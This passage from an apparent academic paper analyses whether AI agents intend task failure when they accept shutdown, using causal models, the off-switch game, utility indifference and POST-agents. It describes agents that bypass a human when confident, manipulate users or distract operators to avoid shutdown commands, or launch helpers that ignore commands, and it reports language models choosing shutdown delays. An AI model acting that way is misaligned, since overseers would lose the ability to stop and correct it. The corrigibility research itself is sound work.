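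Definition 4.8 gives a different answer. The robot intends to affect whether the task gets done, so the next step is to fix each result in every setting. Fixing completion gives 2 and fixing non-completion gives 0. The robot therefore intends to bring about only completion, even though it waits so that the human can stop it. If the probabilities were reversed, fixing completion would give −2, and the robot would intend to bring about only non-completion, though it would still wait for the same reasons. Under Definition 6, the robot has both intentions in both cases.

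Deferring to a human does not mean intending every failure that results. Suppose the human makes the wrong decision 10% of the time, whether the task is good or bad. Waiting is then worth 0.54 × 10 − 0.04 × 10 = 5, which still beats acting at once. Under Definition 6, the results are:

| Task | Human's decision | Probability | Result | Does the robot intentionally cause it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
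| Good | Approves | 0.54 | Task done | Yes |
| Good | Objects by mistake | 0.06 | Task undone | No |
| Bad | Objects | 0.36 | Task undone | Yes |
| Bad | Approves by mistake | 0.04 | Task done | No |

If the task is guaranteed not to be completed whenever the human rightly objects, the value of acting at once rises from 2 to 5.6, which is more than 5. Adding the cases where the human objects by mistake is unnecessary and would lower this value. So when the human wrongly stops a good task, the robot did not intend the task to fail, although it accepted a shutdown that it knew might be a mistake.

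The robot observes only that the human objected, so it cannot tell the two failures apart. Whether it intentionally caused the failure therefore depends on something it does not know, just as whether the robotic surgeon intentionally caused survival depended on how the operation went.

An agent that treats commands as evidence will not always accept them. If the task is good with probability p and the human errs with probability q, waiting is worth 10(p − q) and acting at once is worth 10(2p − 1), so waiting is better only if p is less than 1 − q. If the human errs 10% of the time, an agent more than 90% sure of its plan will bypass the human. This may be sensible, as in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not let the child switch it off.

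*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes a trade-off in how certain a robot should be about what the human wants. A robot that is too certain, and knows the human to be irrational, has less incentive to allow a shutdown, while one that is too uncertain defers too readily to be much use. By contrast, an agent that loses 100 by defying a shutdown will comply even if it is sure the human is wrong, provided the task is worth less than 100 to it.

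### An agent that is glad to stop

The hardest case is an agent that welcomes the shutdown command as an excuse to fail at its task. Suppose its utility is U = (1 − T) − 100V, so that task failure adds 1 and defiance still subtracts 100. Complying then yields 1 and carrying on yields −100. Carrying on would yield −99 if task failure were guaranteed, 0 if non-defiance were guaranteed, and 1 if both were. Carrying on matches complying only when both outcomes are guaranteed, so the two form a minimal set and the agent intends its task to fail.

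Now suppose that complying takes effort, which lowers its utility by 2. Complying is then worth −1, and the values of carrying on stay the same. Guaranteeing non-defiance alone gives 0, which is more than −1, so task failure is no longer part of a minimal set. The agent therefore no longer intends the task to fail, although it values the failure as much as before.

This dependence on costs has a sensible interpretation in the shutdown case, though it looked like a flaw when the factory owner's wish to help the unemployed depended on costs in the same way. If non-defiance is guaranteed, the agent can carry on without disobeying anyone, as if the command had never come. When complying carries no penalty, the agent would stop even then, because stopping is worth 1 and carrying on is worth 0. When complying carries a penalty of 2, the agent would carry on, so it stops only because of the command.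 The definitions therefore attribute an intention to fail only to the agent that would have stopped without being told.

This answers the original puzzle about the two agents moving files. If quitting had carried no penalty, the agent that wanted an excuse would have abandoned the job earlier, while the obedient agent would have finished it. That an agent was working when the command arrived is only weak evidence that it wanted to finish, because it may have been avoiding the penalty.

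The agent's gladness that the task fails can also determine whether it complies. Suppose complying costs 2, defying costs 1.5, and the agent values the task's failure at 1. Complying is then worth −1 and carrying on is worth −1.5, so the agent complies. Without the benefit from failure, complying would be worth −2 and the agent would carry on. If the failure were guaranteed even when the agent carried on, carrying on would be worth −0.5, more than complying, so the failure is a minimal set by itself. The failure should clearly count as intended here, since the agent would not have complied without the benefit from it.

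The answer is less clear when complying has no downside for the agent and the agent barely cares about the failure. The definitions would imply that the agent intended the failure even if it were worth only 0.001 to the agent. Finnis and colleagues would disagree. In one of their examples, a company has to halt production for a month, in either January or May. Halting in January would hurt production more, but it would prevent the workers from forming a union and slightly improve the company's short-term finances. The directors choose January to stop the union. They foresee and welcome the financial gain, but Finnis and colleagues hold that the directors did not intend it if it was not among their reasons.

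As with the factory owner, the causal definitions agree with Finnis and colleagues only if the downsides are large enough. If stopping the union was reason enough to choose January, the definitions count the financial gain as a side effect when the lost production costs more than the gain is worth, and as intended when it costs less. Finnis and colleagues say the cost makes no difference, because people may choose exactly as they would if they intended a welcome effect and still not intend it. If so, two boards could differ only in their intentions, and the causal definitions would give the same result for both, as they do for two bombers who agree about everything.

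Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner are more willing to count welcome effects as intended. In one of their trolley cases, the man on the side track is planning to blow up ten other people. Under their definition, an agent who diverts the trolley intends both to kill him and to save the five, which they call the desired result. If each death has a utility of −1, diverting the trolley is worth −1. Leaving it alone would be worth −10 if only the survival of the five were guaranteed, −6 if only the man's death were, and −1 if both were. The result is easier to accept because this agent would have diverted the trolley even if nobody had been on the main track. Likewise, a benefit of 0.001 would be enough to make the agent in the shutdown model stop unprompted, but it hardly seems fair to call that benefit one of the agent's aims.

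Finnis and colleagues in effect apply the removal test to the directors when they ask whether the directors would reconsider if the financial gain disappeared. Applied to the glad agent, the test implies, as they would want, that the agent did not intend the failure. If a colleague were going to finish the job anyway, complying would be worth 0 instead of 1, and the agent would still comply. But the test has the same problem here as it did with Louis's two victims. If the operator were going to treat the agent as defiant whatever it did, complying would be worth −99 and carrying on −100, so the agent would still comply if complying had no other drawback. The test would then imply that the agent did not intend to avoid defiance either, although that is its main reason for stopping.

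Kamm's distinction between acting because an effect will occur and acting in order to cause it offers a subtler approach. *The Loop Case and Kamm's Doctrine of Triple Effect* (2008) discusses Kamm's example of hosts who would not hold a party if they had to clean up alone. They hold it because their guests will feel indebted and help, but not in order to make them feel indebted.

An agent can accept shutdown under similar conditions. Suppose it would refuse to stop if that left the half-moved files unusable, but it knows that stopping will trigger a backup system that restores them. With U = 10T − 100V and the files restored, complying is still worth 0. Carrying on would still be worth −90 even if the backup were guaranteed to run, so in this case the definitions agree with Kamm that the agent does not intend to make the backup run, although it would not have complied otherwise.

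*Intentions, motives and the doctrine of double effect* (2010) builds on Kamm's distinction to defend a strict definition, under which an agent intends an effect only if the effect is its end or the agent believes that the effect is part of the causal sequence leading to its end. For the agent that only wants to avoid defiance, that sequence includes shutdown but not task failure, so the strict definition gives the same result as the guarantee test. For the glad agent, the answer depends on whether the failure is one of its ends or just a bonus. The utility function specifies how much the failure is worth, but not whether it is an end.

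Whether a failure the agent welcomes counts as intended may depend on why one is asking. An engineer deciding whether to trust an agent has good reason to care whether it would abandon its work as soon as nobody objected, and the definitions identify such agents. Someone assigning blame may care more about what the agent was aiming at. The disagreement matters less for agents that lose something important by stopping. If an agent values its task at 10 and the electricity saved by shutting down at 1, the saving is a side effect of obeying, because losing the task outweighs it.

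The table compares the agents. In the off-switch game, "complying" means that the robot waits, and "carrying on" means that it acts at once. The last column shows whether there is an ICI on task completion.

| Agent | Complying | Carrying on | Carrying on, failure guaranteed | Carrying on, non-defiance guaranteed | Intends task failure? | ICI? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Values the task, minds defiance: 10T − 100V | 0 | −90 | −100 | 10 | No | Yes |
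| Minds only defiance: −100V | 0 | −100 | −100 | 0 | No | No |
| Believes that finishing is harmful: −10T | 0 | −10 | 0 | −10 | Yes | Yes |
| Values the task, but finishing exposes data | 0 | −10 | 0 | −10 | Yes | Yes |
| Defers to a human who is always right | 6 | 2 | 6, if guaranteed where the human objects | Not in the model | Yes, where the human objects | Yes |
| Glad of failure: (1 − T) − 100V | 1 | −100 | −99 | 0 | Yes, together with non-defiance | Yes |
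| Glad of failure, complying costs 2 | −1 | −100 | −99 | 0 | No | Yes |
| Glad of failure, complying costs 2, defying costs 1.5 | −1 | −1.5 | −0.5 | 0 | Yes | Yes |

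## Agents that comply under a constraint or from indifference

Each agent so far has complied because complying gave it more expected utility than carrying on. Engineers have also proposed agents that comply for other reasons. A rule may keep the agent from considering defiance, compensation may leave it with nothing to gain by avoiding a command, or its preferences may not rank stopping against continuing. Both definitions of intention assume an agent that maximises expected utility, so it is unclear what, if anything, they imply about these agents.

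### The two-decision shutdown problem

Carey and Everitt's model starts earlier than the shutdown model used so far, which begins once the command has arrived. Their example is a future chatbot trained to maximise the time a person spends talking to it. The chatbot first decides how to steer the conversation, which can influence whether the user asks it to shut down. It then decides whether to obey or do something else, such as opening a new window and continuing the conversation. Obeying and shutting down are separate variables because a chatbot that obeys may be unable to stop all the subagents it has created, and a user can pull the plug without the chatbot's cooperation.

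They call a policy shutdown instructable if it meets three conditions:

- **Obedience:** the agent is certain to shut down if an intervention makes the user request it.
- **Vigilance:** the policy ensures that the user requests shutdown whenever, given what the user knows, letting the agent continue would be worse for the user than shutting it down.
- **Caution:** shutting the agent down would not leave the user with negative expected utility.

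Without the third condition, an agent could make itself indispensable, so that even a vigilant user would have no reason to request shutdown. Carey and Everitt prove that any policy meeting all three conditions gives the user an expected utility of at least 0. *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents* (Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna, 2024) uses a weaker standard, under which an agent may resist shutdown for a while as long as it shuts down later.

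All three conditions concern behaviour and its consequences, not what the agent attempts, so meeting them is not equivalent to being corrigible. For example, an agent that cures cancer while manipulating its user into giving it more computing power could be shutdown instructable but not corrigible. However, Carey and Everitt point out that the behavioural definition requires no access to the agent's internals and no assumption that it maximises utility. It can therefore be applied to an agent that follows a rule or tosses a coin. Definitions 4.4 and 6 are less flexible because they compare utilities.

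### When a rule forbids defiance

Carey and Everitt propose constrained optimisation, an algorithm that picks the policy with the highest reward among those that meet the three conditions. The reward need not include a term for obedience, because the algorithm never selects a disobedient policy. The algorithm is hard to apply directly, because vigilance and caution both refer to the user's true utility function, and engineers who could write that function down could just tell the agent to maximise it.

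In the shutdown model, let U = 10T and suppose a rule forbids the agent to carry on after a command. Complying is worth 0 and carrying on would be worth 10. If the reference set includes carrying on, it beats complying even with no outcome held fixed. The empty set therefore passes the guarantee test and, as in a tie, the agent intends nothing. Under Definition 4.1, the compliance is not even an intended action, because a better action was available, as it was for the person who eats a third slice of cake against their better judgement.

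One could reply that the agent never had the option of carrying on. Ward and colleagues restrict the reference set to policies that the agent "could have followed instead", and an agent that cannot select a disobedient policy arguably could not have followed one. The reference set is then empty, so Definition 4.1 again implies that the agent did not intend to comply, this time because there is no alternative to compare with complying. On either view, the agent does not intend its task to fail, but it also does not intend to shut down.

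A constrained agent can still have intentions about how it complies. Suppose the rule gives it a minute to tidy up. Leaving the half-moved files usable preserves half the task's value, which is 5, and takes effort worth −1. Tidying up first is then worth 4, and stopping at once is worth 0. If an intervention guaranteed usable files, stopping at once would be worth 5, so the agent tidies up with the intention of leaving the files usable. Definition 6 gives this result even if the reference set includes the forbidden option of carrying on, since one suitable alternative is enough. Definition 4.4 uses the best alternative, so it would not attribute this intention if the forbidden option were included. Anyone applying Definition 4.4 to a constrained agent should therefore leave forbidden options out of the reference set.

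Whether the agent counts as intending to comply depends on where the modeller puts the rule. If the utility function includes a penalty of 100 for defiance, the agent intends to shut down and to avoid defiance. If the rule is a prohibition outside the utility function, the agent intends neither, although it behaves the same way in both cases unless a task is worth more than 100.

This difference arises because the prohibition is missing from the agent's utilities, which removes the agent's intentions. It does not depend on the prohibition being absolute, since utilities can also express absolute priorities. Non-Archimedean utilities allow one consideration to matter so much that no amount of another can make up for it, and *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues that safe AI needs them. Suppose the agent compares options by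 defiance first and considers the task only to break ties. Carrying on loses because it involves defiance. If an intervention guaranteed non-defiance, carrying on would win because the task would get done, so non-defiance passes the test. If an intervention guaranteed task failure instead, carrying on would still involve defiance and would still lose. An ordinary penalty gives the same results.

Under these definitions, a constrained agent can also have an intention if the constraint doesn't change what it does. The agent that believes finishing would do harm would stop even without a rule, so it still intends its task to fail. If the rule is the only thing stopping the agent from carrying on, it has no intention under the guarantee test.

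### When the penalty falls on the act

A designer could instead make the agent averse to the act of carrying on, regardless of its consequences. Let the agent's utility be 10T, minus 100 if it decides to carry on. Complying has utility 0.

| Results guaranteed | Utility of carrying on | At least 0? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 − 100 = −90 | No |
| Shutdown | 0 − 100 = −100 | No |
| No defiance | 10 − 100 = −90 | No |
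| Task failure | 0 − 100 = −100 | No |
| All three | 0 − 100 = −100 | No |

If an agent cares only about outcomes, guaranteeing all of them always makes the alternative as good as the chosen action. Here the alternative stays worse, because the penalty is attached to the decision itself. Under Definition 4.4, the agent therefore intends no outcome. But complying is its best option, so Definition 4.1 implies that it complies intentionally. Definition 6 allows decision and utility variables into minimal sets, but this adds little. Guaranteeing the decision just turns carrying on into complying, and guaranteeing the utility cancels the penalty. The agent can count as intending its own decision or the avoidance of the penalty, but not the shutdown or the failure.

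This agent also behaves differently from one whose utility penalizes defiance as an outcome. Suppose a hardware switch is certain to stop the agent. With U = 10T − 100V, trying to carry on is then worth 0, the same as complying, so the agent has no reason not to try. An agent penalized for the act itself would still lose 100 by trying.

Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, calls a trained aversion to resisting shutdown "Reliable Aversion" and considers it a good goal that engineers may well fail to achieve. It is difficult to train because which acts count as resistance depends on what people want. For example, an agent that avoids an early shutdown is resisting if it does so by manipulating its user, but not if it does so by satisfying its user.

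In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) is more hopeful about agents that care how they respond to a request. A theorem of Thornley's implies that an agent will reliably try to prevent its shutdown button from being pressed if it prefers what it expects to happen when the button stays unpressed. The theorem assumes, among other things, that the agent cares only about the results and not about whether it has tried to tamper with the button. Thorstad objects that an agent that respects human preferences would care about that once someone had asked it to stop. Thorstad's dog would rather eat something disgusting off the pavement than leave it, but when told to drop it, the dog would rather drop it than disobey. If the dog is averse to disobeying as such, and not to being scolded, the definitions imply that it intends to drop the thing and has no further aim.

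### Indifference to the command

Utility indifference, an older proposal that Carey and Everitt analyse, is meant to remove an agent's motive for influencing the shutdown command. The agent has a utility for its task and a shutdown utility that applies once the command arrives. It also receives compensation if the command arrives, calculated so that its expected total utility is the same either way.

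Suppose the file-moving agent gets utility 10 for finishing and obeys any command it receives. If it leaves the operator alone, the command arrives with probability 0.5. If it distracts the operator, the probability falls to 0.1, but the effort reduces its utility by 1. Without compensation, leaving the operator alone is worth 5 and distracting the operator is worth 9 − 1 = 8, so the agent distracts the operator. It does so with the intention of preventing the command, because leaving the operator alone would be worth 9, more than distracting, if the commands that distraction prevents were sure not to arrive anyway.

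With compensation, leaving the operator alone is worth 10 and distracting the operator is worth 9, so the agent does not interfere. Fixing whether the command arrives changes neither value. Only guaranteeing that distraction takes no effort raises its value to 10. The agent therefore leaves the operator alone to save effort, and does not intend to affect the command. If distraction took no effort, both options would be worth 10, and the agent would have no intention behind its choice and no reason not to distract the operator.

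Although the agent is indifferent to receiving the command, it is not indifferent to obeying it. Once the command has arrived, the compensation of 10 is fixed and the agent loses 100 if it fails to shut down, so complying is worth 10 and carrying on is worth −90. If shutdown were guaranteed, carrying on would be worth 10, but if task failure were guaranteed, it would still be worth −90. The agent therefore intends to shut down but does not intend its task to fail, like the agent that minds only defiance.

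An agent can suppress commands without intending to. In one of Carey and Everitt's counterexamples, the agent's ordinary reward is higher if it manipulates the user, and a manipulated user may fail to request shutdown even when they want it. A utility-indifferent agent manipulates the user and then obeys whatever request it receives, leaving the user with an expected utility of −1/4, compared with 0 from shutting down. Suppose that manipulation raises the agent's utility from 10 to 11. Even if the user would make the same requests without being manipulated, not manipulating would still be worth only 10, so the agent would still manipulate the user, and the missing requests are a side effect.

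Utility indifference also gives the agent no reason to prepare for a command. If it could launch a helper program that ignores commands but makes the finished task worth 11, it would do so, since the compensation would make up for any loss if a command came. Causal indifference, a later proposal, fixes this by scoring a policy in two imagined cases, one where an intervention produces the command and one where an intervention prevents it. If the command comes, the running helper reduces the score by 100, so launching it scores 11 − 100 = −89 in total, compared with 10 for not launching it. If the helper were guaranteed to stop on command, launching it would score 11, and the agent would launch it. The agent therefore intends to keep everything stoppable when it refrains from launching the helper.

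A causally indifferent agent may know that it can influence the operator, but its objective leaves out that influence. Definition 6 requires the objective to be an expected utility in the agent's own causal model, so it does not apply directly. If we apply it to the imagined cases, no path runs from the agent's first decision to the command, so the agent cannot intend to affect the command. This result seems right, but it depends on a model that the agent does not believe.

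### Preferences that do not rank stopping against continuing

Compensation has to be exact, because the agent has a motive to prevent the command if compensation is slightly too low and to provoke it if compensation is too high. Thornley proposes a more robust kind of indifference, based on incomplete preferences. A trajectory is a possible life of the agent, and its length is the time until shutdown. A POST-agent (Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories) has preferences between many trajectories of the same length, but none between trajectories of different lengths. Thornley uses "lacking a preference" to mean that the agent chooses at random.

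No utility function can represent such preferences. In Thornley's analogy, someone chooses at random between pistachio and mint ice cream, and also between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, but always chooses mint with chips over plain mint. Pistachio would need the same utility as both kinds of mint, which is impossible because mint with chips must have more utility than plain mint. A POST-agent's preferences are even less complete, because no improvement to a longer trajectory, however large, would make the agent prefer it to a shorter one.

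The inequality in the guarantee test therefore has to be rewritten in terms of preferences. The test could require that the agent find the alternative at least as good as complying, or only that the agent not prefer complying to the alternative. These versions are equivalent if the agent's preferences are complete. *Constructive Decision Theory* (2009) notes that the decision theorist Leonard Savage chose "is not preferred to" as the basic relation because it is difficult to distinguish indifference from incompleteness.

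Suppose a POST-agent happens to comply, which gives it a short trajectory with the task undone.

| Results guaranteed | What carrying on would lead to | Is it at least as good as complying? | Is complying not preferred to it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Long trajectory, task done | No | Yes |
| Task failure | Long trajectory, task undone | No | Yes |
| Shutdown | Short trajectory, task undone | Yes | Yes |

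If the alternative has to be at least as good, shutdown is a minimal set under Definition 6, and the agent intends to shut down. But if it had carried on, the same reasoning would imply that it intended to keep running, so it would count as intending whichever length it picked at random, which can't be right. Definition 4.4 avoids this because its clause (b) requires complying to be strictly better than the alternative when nothing is guaranteed, and here neither is better. If the inequality only requires that complying is not preferred, the empty set passes and the agent intends nothing under either definition. This second version of the inequality suits a random choice better. Neither version implies that the agent intends its task to fail.

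An agent that obeys only half the time is of little use to an operator. *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem* uses a different notion of lacking a preference, in which the agent will not give up either option to get the other. Such an agent keeps whichever option it already has, so it would reliably accept shutdown if shutdown were the default, but keep running if running were the default. Thornley objects that some choices have no obvious default.

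Thornley's own answer is that resisting shutdown usually lowers the agent's utility at each trajectory length. POST and some further conditions imply that an agent maximises expected utility while ignoring the probabilities of different lengths, much as a person might act if certain that nothing they did could change their chance of dying. In the example of the distracted operator, such an agent compares the options separately for each length. If the shutdown command comes, leaving the operator alone is worth 0 and distracting them is worth −1. If it does not come, the values are 10 and 9. The agent therefore leaves the operator alone. If we give the two lengths any fixed weights, the guarantee test implies that it does so only to save effort.

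*Towards shutdownable agents generalizing stochastic choice* reports experiments that trained two small language models, Qwen and Llama, in this way, by reducing their reward for repeatedly choosing trajectories of the same length. In tests where delaying shutdown would lower the score at every length, Qwen chose the delay with an average probability of 0.62 before training and 0.30 afterwards. Llama's average fell from 0.42 to 0.23. A control test offered a delay that would improve the score at every length, which a neutral agent should accept. The trained Qwen model favoured this delay, but the trained Llama model was still reluctant to choose it, which looks more like an aversion to influencing shutdown than indifference to its timing.

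Neutrality can also make an agent less useful. Thorstad describes a simple game that lasts two steps unless the agent presses a button, which adds three more steps and gives the agent time to collect an extra coin. An ordinary agent presses the button, but a neutral agent presses it only half the time, however many coins the extra steps would bring.

### A rule without an aim, or a test out of its depth

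The definitions can use decision rules other than expected utility. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner suggest trying maximin, which means choosing the action whose worst result is least bad, or using a set of probability measures instead of one.

Maximin causes no problems in the shutdown model. Suppose the agent does not know whether finishing the task would be worth 10 or −10. Complying is worth 0 in either case, and the worst result of carrying on is −10, so the agent complies. If the task were guaranteed to fail only where finishing would do harm, the worst result of carrying on would be 0, as good as complying. The agent therefore intends the failure where finishing would be worth −10 but not where it would be worth 10, which seems right. A set of probability measures is harder to handle. If the agent prefers one option to another only when it is better under every measure, the agent's preferences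 are incomplete, and the two versions of the inequality can again give different results.

So the guarantee test can work with any decision rule that ranks the agent's options. The constrained agent is different because its choice goes against its ranking. One response is to accept that this agent intends no outcome. In *Intention* (1957), the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe describes intentional actions as those to which a certain sense of the question "Why?" applies, and the answer need not mention anything the agent hopes to achieve. A guest may hang up a hat because the host said to, and someone may take revenge because of a past wrong. On this view, "the operator told me to" could be a complete reason for shutting down. The agent would shut down intentionally but without any further aim, and the failure of its task would not be part of its reason.

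The other response is that the definitions do not apply to such an agent, so the absence of a minimal set is not evidence about its aims. In discussing a behavioural version of their definition, Ward and colleagues say that attributing intentions to a system is more appropriate the better it can be modelled as maximising utility. A constrained agent maximises utility among the options its rule permits, but it does not choose between obeying and defying the rule by maximising utility.

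Anscombe's view fits the agent with a penalty on the act. Complying is that agent's best option, so it is intentional under Definition 4.1, and no outcome passes the test because the agent cares about the act itself. The view fits the constrained agent less well. Suppose a software fault shut down an agent that valued its task at 10 and intended to finish it. If we modelled the shutdown as the agent's choice, the agent would have chosen 0 over 10, and the definitions would give the same results as for an agent that was following a rule. To tell the two apart, an observer would have to know what made the agent stop, which can't be inferred from its utilities.

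## How the choice of variables changes the answer

Every result so far for the shutdown model depends on treating shutdown, task completion and defiance as three separate variables, with shutdown before the other two. Another modeller could describe the same agent with fewer variables or put them in a different order. The agent's utilities would stay the same, but the definitions might attribute different intentions to it.

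### A trolley on a loop

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner show this with a variant of the trolley problem in which the side track loops back to the main track ahead of the five people. A man is standing on the side track, and the trolley will stop when it hits him. If the side track were empty, diverting the trolley would not save the five.

The first model has separate variables for whether the trolley hits the man, whether he dies, and whether the trolley stops in time to spare the five. The hit causes both the death and the stop. If each death has a utility of −1, pulling the lever yields −1 and not pulling it yields −5.

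| Result guaranteed | Utility of not pulling | At least −1? |
|---|---|---|
| None | −5 | No |
| The trolley hits the man | −1 | Yes |
| The man dies | −6 | No |
| The trolley stops in time | 0 | Yes |

The hit and the stop are each a minimal set that passes the test. The death fails the test on its own, and every larger set that passes includes the hit or the stop, so no minimal set contains the death. The agent therefore intends to hit the man but not to kill him.

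The second model has no variable for the hit, and the man's death is what stops the trolley. Guaranteeing the death now also saves the five, which makes not pulling worth −1 instead of −6. The agent therefore intends the man's death, although it wants and expects exactly what it did before. (The results of −1 are ties, but a small cost of pulling the lever would break them in favour of the same answers.)

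Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner consider the second model appropriate if the agent "cannot even imagine" hitting the man without killing him. They conclude that intention depends heavily on the model, including the choice of variables. They also mention that people usually find pulling the lever less acceptable in the loop case than in the basic case. An intention to kill could explain this only under the second model. But the two cases also differ under the first model, because the agent intends to hit the man in the loop case and not in the basic case.

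### Two other models of shutdown

The same thing happens to the agent with U = 10T − 100V, for which task failure was a side effect in the original model. Suppose a modeller merges shutdown and task completion into one variable that is 1 if the agent shuts down with its task unfinished and 0 if it keeps running and finishes. Guaranteeing the value 1 now rules out defiance as well as task completion.

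Alternatively, suppose the agent can shut down only by first aborting its task. The arrows then run D → T → S → V, and guaranteeing that the task fails also brings about the shutdown. In all three models, complying is worth 0, and the table shows what carrying on would be worth.

| Result guaranteed | Original model | Shutdown and failure merged | Task must end first |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −90 | −90 | −90 |
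| Shutdown | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Task failure | −100 | 0 | 0 |
| No defiance | 10 | 10 | 10 |

In both of the new models, task failure is a minimal set and the agent intends it. This result is less worrying in the merged model, because there the agent intends a single outcome that we can call either "shutdown" or "failure", and the definitions give no reason to prefer either name. An engineer who took the name "failure" as evidence of sabotage would be mistaken.

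In the third model, the failure is a means to shutting down, as getting beans is a means to making coffee. The agent would rather finish its task, but it has to end the task to obey. If the agent believes its situation works this way, the new answer is correct.

However, the third model may wrongly merge closing a file transfer with failing the task. Suppose the agent's process cannot exit while a transfer is open. The agent then needs to close the transfer, but it doesn't need the files to stay unmoved forever. We can give closing the transfer its own variable, with arrows to both shutdown and task completion. Guaranteeing the closure then makes carrying on worth 0, but guaranteeing only the task failure makes it worth −100, so the failure is a side effect again.

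The failure itself is a means only if the shutdown depends on it. For instance, a scheduler might release the agent only after recording the job as failed. That leaves open whether the job has to fail or only appear to have failed.

### The problem of closeness

Philosophers have asked the same kind of question about killings, such as pushing the man off the footbridge. *Quinn on Double Effect* (Fischer, Ravizza and Copp, 1993) quotes a case of Philippa Foot's in which a large man gets stuck in the mouth of a cave, trapping a party of explorers behind him as the water rises. They have a stick of dynamite, and the question is whether they could say that they intended only to blow him to pieces and merely foresaw his death. Foot thought this claim ridiculous, but she admitted that it would be hard to say how close an effect must be to what people aim at before it counts as part of their aim.

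Jonathan Bennett sharpened the problem in lectures on morality and consequences, published in The Tanner Lectures on Human Values. He began by asking whether each of the two bombers would have been less likely to fly if he had believed that no civilians would die. The answer depends on which of the bomber's other beliefs change with it.

- If nothing else changes, both pilots would still fly. Terror Bomber would still expect the raid to lower morale, and Strategic Bomber would still expect it to destroy the factory.
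- If everything causally connected with the deaths changes, neither would fly. Strategic Bomber would infer from the lack of deaths that the factory was going to survive.
- If only the effects of the deaths change, Terror Bomber would stay at home and Strategic Bomber would fly.

Only the third reading distinguishes between the pilots. Like an intervention, it changes the effects of the deaths and leaves their causes unchanged. Bennett had in effect stated the removal test for a causal model, though he doubted that the difference it reveals matters morally.

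He then applied the question to a surgeon who crushes an unborn child's head to save the mother. The surgeon needs the head to change shape but doesn't need the child to die, so the test implies that the surgeon does not intend the death. Bennett accepted this result, but the same reasoning seems to undermine the original distinction, because Terror Bomber needs the civilians only to *seem* dead, and only until the war ends. *Byproducts, Side-Effects, and the Law of War* (2023) calls a pilot who reasons this way a "sophisticated" terror bomber.

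A causal model offers a partial answer, because it matters how the civilians come to seem dead. Suppose victory is worth 10 to Terror Bomber, the deaths −2 and the flight −1, so that bombing is worth 7 and staying at home is worth 0. If the civilians seem dead because they are dead, and the enemy surrenders because they seem dead, then guaranteeing the deaths makes staying at home worth 8, more than bombing, so Terror Bomber intends the deaths. *Plans and their Accomplishment* makes the same point in words, saying that the pilot chooses to make the civilians seem dead by killing them. The shutdown model in which the task must end first has the same structure.

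But that work also concedes that the reply won't handle more sophisticated cases, such as one from David Lewis. In his case, the enemy's leaders watch from far away and conclude that the city is destroyed when they see the bombs explode, an instant before anybody dies, so the deaths come too late to persuade anyone. If the deaths were guaranteed, staying at home would be worth −2, so they count as a side effect. Yet the pilot seems no better than an ordinary terror bomber.

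Whether the agent with the strict scheduler intends its task to fail depends on what the scheduler checks. If the scheduler checks whether the files have arrived, their absence causes the record of failure, and the agent intends the failure. If the scheduler reads only a log entry that the agent writes as it stops, the failure is a side effect.

### Using the agent's own model

The definitions already include one reply to the problem, since the variables and arrows are supposed to be the agent's own. The agent's beliefs therefore settle the order of the variables. If the agent believes it has to abort its task before it can shut down, it intends the failure, even if the operating system would have let it exit immediately.

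It is harder to find out whether the agent treats shutdown and failure as one variable or two. One could offer it a second program that would finish the task after the agent was shut down. An agent with separate variables would accept, as before, but an agent with the merged variable cannot represent being shut down while the task gets done, so it would see no point in the offer.

However, the offer might teach the agent a distinction it had not made before, and the experiment would then reveal the agent's new model instead of the one it used when it stopped. Ward and colleagues describe a similar difficulty with GPT-4, which translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4 but refused once the user mentioned C-4 by name. GPT-4 may not have connected the instructions with the explosive until then.

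Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's suggestion about imagination gives a rule for deciding when to merge. It favours the original shutdown model for any agent that knows other programs can finish jobs, because such an agent can imagine somebody finishing this one even when it is certain that nobody will.

The rule has the odd result that an agent's intentions depend on how imaginative the agent is. Suppose two people pull the lever on the loop for the same reasons, both certain that the man will die, but only one can imagine him surviving the collision. Under the rule, only the person who cannot imagine this intends his death. The rule also does little to resolve the case of the sophisticated bomber. He can easily imagine the civilians getting up again after the war, so he intends their deaths only if the deaths cause the appearance of death.

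### Links that are not causes

Another approach is to look at how the two outcomes are related, regardless of what the agent can imagine. On the simplest version, crushing the child's head is the same act as killing the child, so anyone who intends the first intends the second. Bennett replied that a man's pulling a trigger may be the same act as his killing his wife, even though he intended only to pull the trigger. On the simple version, too many acts also count as intentional killing. As Fitzpatrick explains, diverting the trolley in the basic case is equally an act of killing the man on the side track, whose death was supposed to be a side effect.

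Fitzpatrick then describes a better proposal by another philosopher, William Fitzpatrick, which compares states of affairs instead of acts. If an agent knows that one state of affairs constitutes another, rather than merely causing it, the agent cannot intend the first and only foresee the second. Being struck by a trolley constitutes being hurt, so someone who pushes a man in front of a trolley intends to hurt him. By contrast, throwing a switch only causes a man on the side track to be hurt.

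Causal models give this proposal some independent support. An intervention changes a variable without changing its causes, which makes sense only if the variable could vary independently of them. If one state of affairs consists in another, there is no mechanism between them to override, so the modeller should represent both with a single variable.

In the shutdown model, the obvious variables to merge are shutdown and defiance, because once the command has arrived, defying it means continuing to run. If we merge them and leave task completion separate, guaranteeing shutdown makes carrying on worth 0, and guaranteeing task failure makes it worth −100. The failure is still a side effect, so the proposal supports the original answer.

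But whether shutting down and failing the task should be separate variables depends on the task. If the task is to move files to a new server, another program could finish it, so shutting down causes the job to stay undone but is a separate event. Suppose instead that the agent's task is to watch the server itself until midnight, and the shutdown command arrives at ten. Shutting down at ten is then the same event as ending the watch early. One variable should represent both, so an agent that intends to shut down also intends its task to fail.

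This seems tolerable if it means only that the agent intends to stop watching, but wrong if "intends to fail" is supposed to describe how the agent saw its choice. Alison Hills, whom Fitzpatrick quotes, objects to closeness on similar grounds. A bomber may intend to destroy the ball-bearing factory without intending to destroy the largest factory in the city, even if they are the same factory.

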